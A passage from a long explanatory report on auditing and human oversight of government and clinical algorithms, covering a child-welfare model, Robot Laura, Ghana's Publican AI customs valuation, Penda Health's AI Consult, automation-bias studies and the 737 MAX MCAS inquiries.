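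The headline figure is inexact. GobLab's assessments and the thirteen that Eticas carried out in Africa and Asia Pacific add up to more than 25, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard must have either counted each group as one entry or left some out. They describe no search method, and their count misses audits that agencies commission and keep private. There may be many of these, since Eticas alone has completed two, one of the child-welfare model described below and the other of a national job-matching algorithm with more than 25,000 registered job seekers.

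Galdon Clavell has a professional interest in more audits being done, both through Eticas and as president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. But anyone could refute a low count of audits by naming the ones it missed. The claim that every system examined had room for improvement is harder to check.

### A child-welfare model that missed a quarter of cases

The institution that funded the child-welfare model in the unnamed Southern Cone country prompted an audit of the model. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody released it. Six years later, Eticas disclosed the main findings without naming the country, so outsiders cannot verify them.

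The auditors found that the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, although officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. Of five candidate outcomes, the model could predict this one best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because the programme has no places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases.

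The developers reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. This means that if one child who was later separated and one who was not are picked at random, the model has a 94 per cent chance of ranking the separated child higher. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. At the threshold that triggers an alert, however, the model detected only 73 per cent of the separated children.

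Separation is rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000, and this determines how many alerts are right. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not give that share, but their figures allow an illustration. It assumes that the model flags the top 5 per cent of all 3.9 million children, that the 73 per cent applies at exactly that threshold, and that 3 in 1,000 holds for the whole group. There would then be 11,700 cases and 195,000 flagged children, and about 8,540 of the cases would be among the flagged:

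share of flagged children who are cases = 0.73 × 0.003 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 0.044, or about 1 in 23

The real share may differ, partly because only pilot municipalities received the monthly lists of priority cases. On these assumptions, a flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to be a case, and about 1 in 1,170 unflagged children is a case. Such a model could help an office decide whom to visit first, but a flag would be a poor reason to suspect a particular family. Some of the other 22 flagged children may still need another kind of help.

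Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the rarity of separation inflates the AUC of 0.94, but strictly, AUC does not depend on how common the event is. Caseworkers therefore cannot tell from it how many alerts are right. The two reported figures are consistent. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 implies a detection rate of about 70 per cent when 5 per cent of children are flagged. A caseworker who hears "94 per cent accurate" may ignore children without an alert, so the auditors recommended telling staff the detection rate instead.

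The auditors also compared predictions across groups. The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, yet indigenous children received higher risk predictions than others. The model predicted high risk for citizens at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children, probably because many migrant children lack a national identity number and so hardly appear in the records. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. These gaps do not prove that the model is wrong about any group, since real separation rates may differ too. To show whether it is, the auditors would have to publish the missed cases and false alarms for each group.

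One defect is that the system scores children aged 16 and 17, and children without information on their parents, every month, even though the developers excluded both groups from training and testing. Eticas does not know whether the ministry adopted any of its recommendations, and assumes the model is still running.

### Robot Laura's errors by sex and age

The Robot Laura audit is public, so readers can check its conclusions against its data. The Inter-American Development Bank says the company volunteered for it. The developers trained the general model on about 121,000 stays at six Brazilian hospitals, according to the bank's full report, *Robô Laura* (2021). The model uses five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, along with details such as age, sex and ward, to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Each hospital's medical team chooses the probability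 above which a patient counts as high risk.

The auditors compared predictions with outcomes for patients at one hospital in southern Brazil in 2020. They excluded seven patients under 18 because there were too few to assess. The table shows the auditors' counts for the other 2,867.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths the system missed | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
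| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 1 (5.0%) | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 102 | 58 (57%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | 114 | 48 (42%) |
| Men 60 and over | 807 | 155 | 9 (5.8%) | 290 | 146 (50%) |
| Women 60 and over | 698 | 122 | 6 (4.9%) | 256 | 116 (45%) |

The system flagged 818 patients, nearly twice the 421 who died, and missed 23 deaths. The hospital deliberately set a low threshold, a probability of 0.069, accepting many false alarms to miss few dying patients. The auditors note that the threshold reflects how many patients the staff can attend to, and that patients just above and just below it face almost the same risk.

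Their best-known conclusion is that the system underestimates risk for women aged 18 to 39, and they advised the hospital to warn its staff. The data hardly support this conclusion. The system missed one death in 12 among these women, against one in 20 among men of the same age. One more missed death would have doubled the women's rate to 17 per cent, and one fewer would have made it zero.

The auditors also cite the low share of flagged young women who died, 39 per cent against 68 per cent for young men. But this suggests that the system overestimates young women's risk. It flagged 28 young women when 12 died, and 28 young men when 20 died, so young women received more false alarms for each death. Part of the gap is expected, because fewer of the women died and false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when an event is rarer. False alarms can do harm by drawing a nurse away from someone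 sicker, but warning staff that the system underestimates young women's risk could lead them to adjust in the wrong direction.

Any warning system already in use is also hard to audit, because when a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the records show a false alarm. The audit could not separate such successes from mistakes, and it did not test whether the alerts reduced deaths. It cites a small earlier study by Kalil and colleagues, which compared 60 patients before and after one hospital installed the system. Average time to attention fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time from the first sign of infection to an antibiotic prescription did not change significantly.

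The audit was still useful. It found that hospital staff did not fully learn how accuracy varies between groups, and that the system used bed numbers to disguise patients' identities, which made patients easier to re-identify. It also found that the probabilities were least reliable in the middle of the range. However, the company supplied all the records, and they came from only one of about 40 clinics and hospitals.

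### Lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific

Eticas and GIZ used a less demanding method for the thirteen systems they assessed together. FAIR Forward, a GIZ programme, developed the method with Eticas and outside experts, and GIZ published a guide to it, *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024). IRCAI (2025), a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, reports that the first trials covered seven projects in six countries. The assessors begin with a survey and a scoping call, study the project's documents and sometimes its code and data, and then question the developers in detail. They then report on the risks and possible remedies, and follow up later.

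Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the assessments found significant risks in every system. In Uganda, a project that estimates coffee yields from photographs needed to balance its data on men and women better and anonymise farmers' records before releasing them. For Rwanda's landslide warning system, the assessors recommended adding data on population and construction, because a map based on old landslides will miss newly built-up slopes. The farming-advice platform in Kenya and Bihar had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads.

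Early fixes like these are cheap, and the developers cooperated willingly. The assessments provide much less evidence about services already in operation. Most of the projects were young and many concerned agriculture, so there were few outcomes to measure. Teams gained no certificate or advantage in bidding for contracts by following the advice, and whether they followed it depended on their own commitment and resources.

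### How Telangana kept its system closed

Samagra Vedika, the welfare system in Telangana, combines records on pensions, land, vehicles, electricity and much else. Departments spell names and addresses differently, so the software scores each pair of records for similarity and treats pairs above a threshold as the same person. A wrong match can therefore list a poor family as the owners of somebody else's car. This seems to have happened to Maher Bee, who was refused subsidised food because the system listed her family as car owners, according to an Al Jazeera investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center.

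Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit the system. Journalists and independent researchers had used India's right-to-information law to request its code and data. The authority refused, saying the vendor, Posidex Technologies, had rights over them. The law allows officials to release trade secrets when the public interest justifies it, but the authority did not consider whether it did.

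Amnesty then tried to test EntityMatch, the general product Posidex had based the system on. The requests had at least revealed how the state organised its data, so the researchers could have invented realistic records, submitted them and studied which ones the software matched, but the price was too high. Even a successful test would have left some doubt about Telangana's version, which may use different settings. Amnesty notes that nearly all successful outside audits of this kind have examined systems that a public agency had built or legally owned.

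Jayesh Ranjan, the state's principal secretary for information technology, told Al Jazeera that the earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The old method may have been worse, but without error rates for the new one, neither he nor Amnesty can show which method wrongly excludes more people. The South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan* reports that rights organisations have called on the state to audit the system and disclose how it works.

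### What national audit offices have examined

A supreme audit institution, or national audit office, usually has a legal right to see public records, which Amnesty lacked. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European organisation of these offices, is a large recent attempt to use that right. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve offices worked through more than 92 shared questions on nine topics, including strategy, budgets, security, staffing and government projects. The countries were Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

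Every country reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside providers for some of its infrastructure. All had an oversight body, but only about half had published guidelines on AI, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Government projects did not consistently include monitoring and evaluation, and those that measured results often focused on efficiency. Some offices could not get answers to all the questions.

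The audit offices examined how prepared their governments were. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations*, one of the national reports, describes the purpose the same way. Questions about preparedness can establish that a ministry never evaluates its systems, but they would not reveal that a particular model misses a quarter of cases.

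In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined a service that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity online. It found that the ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports, although the province's directive requires testing. An auditor can make such a finding by reading the reports and asking what officials did about them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025) review audits of algorithmic systems by national offices and say that research on how these offices are adapting is scarce.

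Published audits of specific AI systems by African audit offices are hard to find, though some may exist. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full audit by anyone in the Caribbean. Their count does not cover the Pacific islands, so it is unclear whether any have been done there.

Kenya's Office of the Auditor-General has done similar audits of non-AI government systems. It audited eCitizen, the government's online services platform, and recommended that the company running it hand control to the state, according to The Standard's *Hand over eCitizen platform to State*. The auditor also wanted officials to document, review and approve every change to the software, and to train staff to run it. The office's *Auditor General's Special Audit Report on Public Investment Management Information Systems* examined another government system, under a constitutional mandate that covers financial, compliance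 and performance audits. The questions about control and undocumented changes would apply equally to an AI system.

Kenya's audit office also has skills in performance auditing, which examines whether a public service achieves its purpose. It has trained about 127 staff through a dedicated course and published 67 performance audits, according to AFROSAI-E (2026), the body for Africa's English-speaking audit offices. Even without anyone who can build a model, it could plausibly ask the Social Health Authority what it did about its consultants' warning. Smaller offices have less capacity for new work. Eswatini's has just over 80 audit officers, and ITWeb Africa's *Eswatini audit office integrates AI in new strategy* describes a plan for them to use digital tools in their own audits, which is different from auditing AI.

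### What an auditor can learn without the model

The statistical part of the Robot Laura audit used only patient records that listed scores and outcomes. From such records, an auditor can calculate how many cases a system misses, how many alerts are false, and whether either rate differs between groups. This requires only modest statistics and no code from the vendor. A hospital or ministry often already has the outcomes, but it must also save each score when the system produces it, along with the model version.

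Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the "black box" is largely a myth, and that auditors mostly need to know what happened to people. They also admit that this data often does not exist, because developers have no incentive to collect it and public bodies may lack the means. Even a careful agency will miss some outcomes. If a system rates a child as low risk and nobody reports the child's abuse, the prediction looks correct. A family wrongly removed from a welfare list may disappear from the data. To find these cases, auditors would have to visit a sample of people the system excluded or did not flag.

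An auditor who can submit test cases learns more. The auditor can change one detail in an invented record, such as the spelling of a name, and see whether the result changes. Amnesty wanted this kind of access, which a vendor can provide without revealing its source code.

Other findings depend on the documents, the training data or the model itself. The child-welfare auditors needed such material to learn why the developers chose family separation as the outcome and which children they left out of training. They also found that the model gave heavy weight to very rare traits, such as a mother's recorded substance abuse, though it could not estimate those weights reliably. Outcome records might have shown that predictions for some families were poor, but not that these weights were a cause. Amnesty International therefore asks for data, documentation and code together. A ministry can decide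 to stop using a system from its error rates alone, but to repair one it will usually need the vendor's help or files.

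## Can officials overrule the system?

An audit can take months, and in the meantime officials have to deal with each wrong result as it appears. To overrule the system, an official, like a nurse who doubts an alert, needs permission, information, time and protection from penalties for disagreeing in good faith. The permission must cover results that are too high as well as those that are too low.

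Ghana's customs service is a hard test of these conditions. Since March 2026 its officers have had to use Publican AI, a system that checks the values importers declare for their goods. *What the Kontomire seller knows that Publican AI doesn't* (Bortey, 2026) reports that the vendor is Truedare, a company registered in Cyprus. Critics dispute what the contract will cost.

### How Publican AI flags a declaration

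Customs duty is usually a percentage of the goods' value, so an importer who understates the price pays less. Tech Labari's *Controversy Brewing at Ghana's Ports After Integration of a Controversial AI Platform* gives the government's estimate of the problem: between 2020 and 2025, banks sent more than $127 billion out of Ghana, while importers declared only $52 billion of goods. Some of the difference must be payments for services and debts, which don't pass through a port, but even critics of the system accept that undervaluation is a serious problem.

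According to customs officials in Nunoo's (2026) *GRA says Publican AI boosting revenue mobilisation, trade compliance*, Publican analyses bank transfers, trade documents and past customs records, then shows officers risk indicators on a declaration's value, classification and origin. Anthony Sarpong, head of the Ghana Revenue Authority (GRA), explained the value check in an interview reported in MyJoyOnline's *Publican AI system doesn't determine values, it flags suspicious transactions*. The system finds the highest and lowest prices at which a commodity has sold worldwide. It passes a declared price within that range and sends one below it to an officer. The importer can then try to prove that the low price is genuine.

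According to Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders, importers raise concern over Publican AI* (2026), the Ministry of Finance described a different rule, under which Publican flags values below the global average. If honest prices are spread evenly around the average, that rule would flag about half of them. Publican flags roughly a quarter of all declarations, so a lower threshold like the one Sarpong described seems more likely.

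Sarpong's rule could still catch honest importers where there are few comparable sales. Suppose the database holds *n* past prices for a product, and an honest importer's price comes from the same spread of prices. Each of the *n* + 1 prices is then equally likely to be the lowest:

chance of flagging an honest price = 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The chance is 1 per cent with 99 comparable sales and 25 per cent with three. The live system probably uses a more elaborate method, but thin data would still be a problem. Bortey argues that global databases miss the prices of second-hand goods and the prices that small Ghanaian traders negotiate in person in Dubai or China.

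MyJoyOnline's commentary *How Publican AI Sees Your Declaration* describes three reference values, A, B and C, from lowest to highest, that apply once a declaration is flagged. If the declared value is between A and C, the officer can accept or adjust it. If it is below A, the officer asks for evidence such as bank transfers and shipping bills. If the evidence does not satisfy the officer, the value appears to rise to B. Suppose A is $10,000 and B is $13,000. An importer who declares $10,000 may keep that value, while one who declares $9,900 and cannot prove it pays duty on $13,000. This account is a commentator's and is not drawn from technical documents, but it would explain why traders complained of abrupt increases.

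### Permission to go lower

On 10 March the GRA sent all ports and stations a "Directive on the Use of the Publican AI System for Imports Clearance Assessment" (Atawoge, *Publican AI rollout not unilateral*, 2026). According to GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026), officers could not complete an assessment at a value below the system's, but if their own value was equal or higher, theirs applied. Officers could therefore overrule Publican when its value was too low, but had no power to reduce a value that was too high.

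Taking the higher of two values pushes assessments up even if neither source is biased. Suppose the system and the officer both estimate the true value correctly on average, with independent errors that follow bell curves of the same width. The average assessment is then:

true value + 0.56 × standard deviation of the errors

If that standard deviation is 10 per cent of the value, importers pay duty on 5.6 per cent too much on average.

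Paul Mensah, general secretary of the Ghana Institute of Freight Forwarders, argued that the directive broke section 68(3) of Ghana's Customs Act of 2015, which prohibits setting a value by taking the higher of two alternatives (GhanaWeb's *Review Publican AI system at the ports* (2026)). The World Trade Organization's valuation agreement, which binds Ghana, contains a similar prohibition. The Act also sets out six valuation methods that customs must try in order, beginning with the price the importer paid. A. M. Mashood, a lawyer writing for MyJoyOnline, explains that officers may move to the next method only after establishing that the previous one does not apply. Benchmarks from a database belong to the sixth and last method.

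The government's best answer is that Publican only flags suspicious declarations, and an officer then values the goods by working through the six methods. If so, nobody is choosing the higher of two values. The GRA seems to have moved to this position quickly. A second directive, dated 16 March, described the system as a tool for decision support and risk analysis and restored the priority of the legal methods. This account comes from the coalition of traders that opposed the system, in Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders declare strike over port valuation dispute* (2026), so it is unlikely to be biased in the GRA's favour.

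It is less clear whether practice at the ports changed. Mashood, writing after 30 July, said officers reportedly still could not finalise a value below the system's. According to Tech Labari, a lower value is possible but needs central review and sign-off. Ghana has since replaced the 2015 Act. Graphic Online's *President Mahama assents to Tribunals Bill, and 9 other bills* reports that the new customs law covers valuation as well as clearance. Mashood points out that the change does not release Ghana from its obligations under the WTO agreement.

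The risk of bribery is a serious argument for limiting officers' discretion. An officer who can lower a value can take a bribe to do so, and undervaluation at Ghana's ports has often depended on an official deliberately ignoring it. The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana says that identical goods used to attract different duties depending on the officer (Nunoo (2026), in *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m*). Setting a minimum value that officers cannot reduce stops them from selling discounts, but it also stops them from correcting mistakes. Allowing reductions only with written reasons and a second signature would let officers correct mistakes while keeping some protection against bribery, provided the second official answers within days.

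Tech Labari and Bortey both write that India and Brazil launched similar systems, met similar objections, then stopped treating the systems' values as binding and used them as risk flags instead. Neither gives a source, and the claim looks wrong for Brazil. Jambeiro Filho, who developed Brazil's SISAM, described it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Customs Selection System through Machine Learning* (2015) as a tool that advises officers on which declarations to inspect, so it was a risk flag from the start. India's Turant Customs is a wider programme of paperless clearance and remote assessment, so it is a poor comparison for a valuation model. The United States and the European Union are better examples. Mashood writes that customs in both may question a suspicious price and ask for documents, but an official must decide whether to reject it.

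### Information, time and penalties

Publican gives officers some reasons for its flags. A table of 20 large cases in the Ministry of Finance's *2026 Mid-year Fiscal Policy Review* (2026) lists grounds such as "web-price check", "weight inconsistency" and "undervaluation risk". An officer can verify a weight inconsistency, but "undervaluation risk", the only ground given for several of the shipments, restates the conclusion. To judge it, an officer would need the comparable sales, their dates and quantities, and the quality of the goods. Officers may see this information on their screens, but importers apparently do not. The coalition demanded the technical documentation and an independent audit.

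Officials told Graphic Online that the system cut classification and valuation from about two hours to about five minutes. Five minutes may be enough for a declaration that raises no concern, but it is too short to check a bank transfer. The Ministry of Finance reports that by 17 July Publican had analysed about 366,000 declarations and sent 24 per cent of them for further review. That is about 88,000 declarations, or nearly 700 a day since the full launch.

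Officers at the ports may not hear appeals against the system's decisions, so an importer who disagrees must apply to a Publican AI Secretariat. *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (allAfrica, 2026) reported in June that the Secretariat sat in Accra only twice a week, so an importer flagged on a Monday waited until Thursday. The report is second-hand and the schedule may have changed. On that schedule, if importers disputed only one flag in fifty, the Secretariat would face almost 50 cases at each sitting.

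During a dispute, the goods sit at the port and storage charges build up. Mashood explains that the deadlines in the 2015 Act also kept running. General goods not cleared within seven days of discharge went to a state warehouse, and after 21 days they could be publicly auctioned. An importer could pay the disputed duty and seek a refund, offer a bank guarantee if one was available, or keep arguing. For a small trader with perishable goods, paying and seeking a refund may be the only realistic option. Graphic Online reports the ministry's reply that importers file declarations weeks before a ship arrives, so they can settle disputes in advance. The ministry also said that appeals had not been abolished and that a committee now hears them instead of an individual.

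GhanaWeb reports that officers who failed to use Publican as their primary tool risked disciplinary action. An officer who wrongly accepts a high value faces no comparable threat. Even after the directive of 16 March, a cautious officer who remembers the first directive has good reason to accept the system's value.

These complaints led to a strike. A meeting with the deputy finance minister on 1 April produced no agreement, and the coalition then announced that its members would stop paying duty and clearing goods for three days from 14 April. It asked for a digital appeals system, written operating procedures and a framework for valuing used goods. Mensah said that the Secretariat had published no procedures or timelines, so traders had to rely on informal channels.

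The coalition later weakened. One member, the Association of Ghana Industries, accepted the system after a demonstration, according to Graphic Online's *AGI throws weight behind customs AI valuation system*. NewsGhana's *Ports Pledge Reform Again as AI Duty Anger Persists* reports that freight forwarders were still demanding the system's suspension in late June. On 28 August the importers' association, which by then supported the system, told Nunoo that disputes were still slow and that duties varied between similar consignments. It asked for time limits on appeals and regular performance reports, which suggests that the strike had not won the main procedural demands.

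### What the revenue figures show

The government's strongest evidence is customs revenue, which Sarpong said in September had risen from about $350 million a month to more than $450 million (Graphic Online, *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly*, 2026). In cedis, he said it had risen from GH¢4 billion a month to GH¢6.1 billion in July (MyJoyOnline).

These comparisons depend on the starting date, and official accounts give several. The Ministry of Finance's monthly figures resolve most of the confusion. The system covered declarations worth under $1 million in duty in January and about $53 million in February, so those months were the pilot. The figure jumped to $285 million in March. The directive was dated 10 March and took effect on 12 March, although Graphic Online gives 11 March for the launch. Sarpong dates full implementation to April, perhaps because it was the first complete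 month. A comparison that starts in April should leave March out of the "before" period, since Publican was already in use at the ports for most of that month.

The ministry credits Publican with $303 million in additional assessed revenue up to 17 July, or 17.5 per cent. This is the duty on the values assessed with Publican minus the duty on the values importers declared. The Publican Secretariat, which also hears the appeals, supplied the figures. The method assumes that without Publican, officers would have accepted every declared value, but they were already adjusting some before 2026. The additional revenue averaged $60 million a month from April to June. If Sarpong's figures are comparable, the other $40 million or so of his monthly increase came from elsewhere. Importers may have declared more honestly because they expected checks, which would be a success for the system, or they may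 have imported more.

Higher revenue does not show that the valuations are correct, because overcharging honest importers raises revenue just as correcting false invoices does. The ministry argues that Publican is not raising values indiscriminately, since the value of imports rose by only 6.3 per cent while assessed revenue rose by 17.5 per cent. This suggests that the increases in value fell on high-duty goods, or that officers moved goods into higher-duty categories, but a system that wrongly overvalued high-duty goods would produce the same pattern.

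Individual cases are more convincing. A cement manufacturer declared imported clinker, the main ingredient of cement, at 3 US cents a kilogram. Publican flagged the price, and the manufacturer's bank payment records showed that it had paid 7.5 cents. An electrical equipment importer declared a unit price of $8,300 to customs but listed the same product at more than $105,000 on the form used to send money abroad. In both cases, investigators had evidence from outside the system.

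The ministry chose these cases, however, and some of its other figures need checking. It reports that reclassifying a shipment of computer equipment worth more than $3 million brought in over GH¢48 million in duty at a 20 per cent rate. At the exchange rate implied by Sarpong's revenue figures, GH¢48 million is about $4 million, which is more than the declared value. In the table of 20 cases, two resin importers have the same declared value and the same assessed value, so one entry may be a duplicate. The table also labels the $17 million gap between declared and assessed values "revenue at risk", although duty is only a fraction of value.

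Auditors could settle much of this by checking a random sample of flagged declarations against bank records. The Secretariat could also publish how many appeals it receives and upholds, figures the ministry's review does not include. Undervaluation has not ended. In late November the customs commissioner warned that under-declaration and false documents were still costing the state significant revenue, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026).

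### A clinical tool that staff can refuse

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic group, gives its clinicians far more freedom to disagree with its AI tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the tool, AI Consult, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record, and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may choose to read, and red for a possible safety problem, with advice the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision and can leave the record unchanged.

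The researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors then checked the records of 5,666 visits for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that using it throughout Penda would prevent a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

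Clinicians did not always follow the AI's alerts. Early in the study, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved. This fell to about 20 per cent as clinicians got used to the tool. In the other group, whose clinicians could not see the alerts, the rate stayed near 40 per cent. Leaving an alert unresolved was probably correct in some cases and a mistake in others, but the overall rate does not distinguish between them.

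Penda's clinicians had permission to overrule the tool, a written explanation and the patient in front of them. But they also had an incentive to comply, because managers tracked unresolved red alerts and encouraged staff to reduce them. This pressure probably contributed to the tool's benefits, since a tool that everyone ignores can't prevent errors. Too much pressure, however, would teach clinicians to clear alerts rather than use their own judgment.

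OpenAI staff were among the co-authors, so the vendor helped evaluate its own product. The doctors who rated the visits also worked from written records, which the tool may have improved more than the care itself. Patients' own reports showed no statistically significant difference; 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the other group said they did not feel better. PATH's separate trial with Penda may show whether patients benefit.

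### Do people notice when the system is wrong?

People who are free to overrule a system may still make mistakes because they trust it too much. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of clinical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

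The effect can be much larger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Expertise helped, but not enough to make even the very experienced radiologists reliable checks on the system.

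Even people trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult correct suggestions from a language model on six cases, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73 per cent. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the second group would have done better alone.

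People may also lose skills as they come to rely on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28 per cent of the time before AI was introduced and 22 per cent of the time afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes could have contributed. If the cause was loss of practice, a manual fallback gets weaker each year that nobody uses it. That would matter even more for the operators of a power grid or water plant.

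Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, while others require officials to have discretion or to play a "meaningful" part. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to supervise algorithms well. Such policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. They also shift blame from the agency that bought the system and the company that built it to the frontline official who uses it.

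Publican fits part of this argument. Sarpong could assure the public that officers make the final decision even though the first directive let them change the system's value in only one direction. But the case also provides some evidence against Green's argument. The legal principle that officers must decide gave traders grounds to challenge the directive, and within a week the GRA had issued another that restored the legal methods, at least on paper.

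There is also evidence that officials can notice bad results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they could recognise a score that made no sense. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that participants in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

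Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight works only if the overseer has the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. On this view, Green is right to distrust a rule that merely puts a person in the process, but the Allegheny staff show that oversight can sometimes work. The Pakistani doctors had the power to intervene and were trained, yet they still missed errors, so an agency cannot assume that its own staff would do better.

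Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case. A state with few technical staff could test oversight on a small scale. During a pilot, customs managers could insert declarations whose true prices are known, some of them wrongly flagged, and count how often officers corrected the value. Ghana's February pilot covered more than 6,000 declarations, but the results officials cite from it are the share flagged and the money raised.

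## Can the state find out why a system failed?

Aviation offers the best evidence that governments with modest technical staff can work out why foreign-made automation failed. Indonesia and Ethiopia each led the inquiry into a crash of the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner, and both found serious fault with its software. Few people would now call that software AI, because it followed a fixed rule and learned nothing from data. But it acted by itself on a false reading, and the pilots had little idea what it was doing.

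### How the trim software acted

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by changing the stabiliser's angle, which pushes the nose up or down. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could also move the stabiliser. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift.

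KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the design of MCAS, which worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps up. If the angle of attack was high, MCAS turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. A pilot could correct the trim with a switch on the control wheel, but this reset MCAS, which could act again a few seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any electric nose-down trim. Boeing's design disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was operating.

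Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high. In the last six and a half minutes, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain's corrections usually lasted at least as long as MCAS's commands. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. Over the next 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. The force needed on the control column passed 100 pounds, above the 75 that safety rules allow.

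Another crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before with the same fault. They switched off electrical power to the trim, turned the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they reported that speed and altitude readings disagreed, but not that they had cut power to the trim or that the stall warning had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight from the recorders. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's was about 15. Once the flaps were up, MCAS, the plane's automated trim software, pushed the nose down for nine seconds. After it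 activated a second time, the pilots cut power to the trim, so a third command had no effect. The power was off for about two and a half minutes. After it was back on, MCAS activated a fourth time, and the recordings ended 23 seconds later.

### Who led the inquiries

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, covers accident investigation. The state where an aircraft crashes has the right to lead the inquiry, but it may delegate the work to another state or a regional agency. The states where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may each appoint an accredited representative, who takes part with technical advisers. If the lead investigators ask, the maker's home state must appoint a representative, and any state must supply relevant information. The investigators work to prevent accidents and do not assign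 blame or liability, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

KNKT therefore led the Indonesian inquiry, although the aircraft, its software and the repaired sensor all came from the United States. Searchers recovered the flight data recorder's memory from the seabed on 1 November, three days after the crash. KNKT read it in its own laboratory, with Boeing and investigators from the United States, Australia and Singapore. According to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, Australia also helped to download and analyse both recorders.

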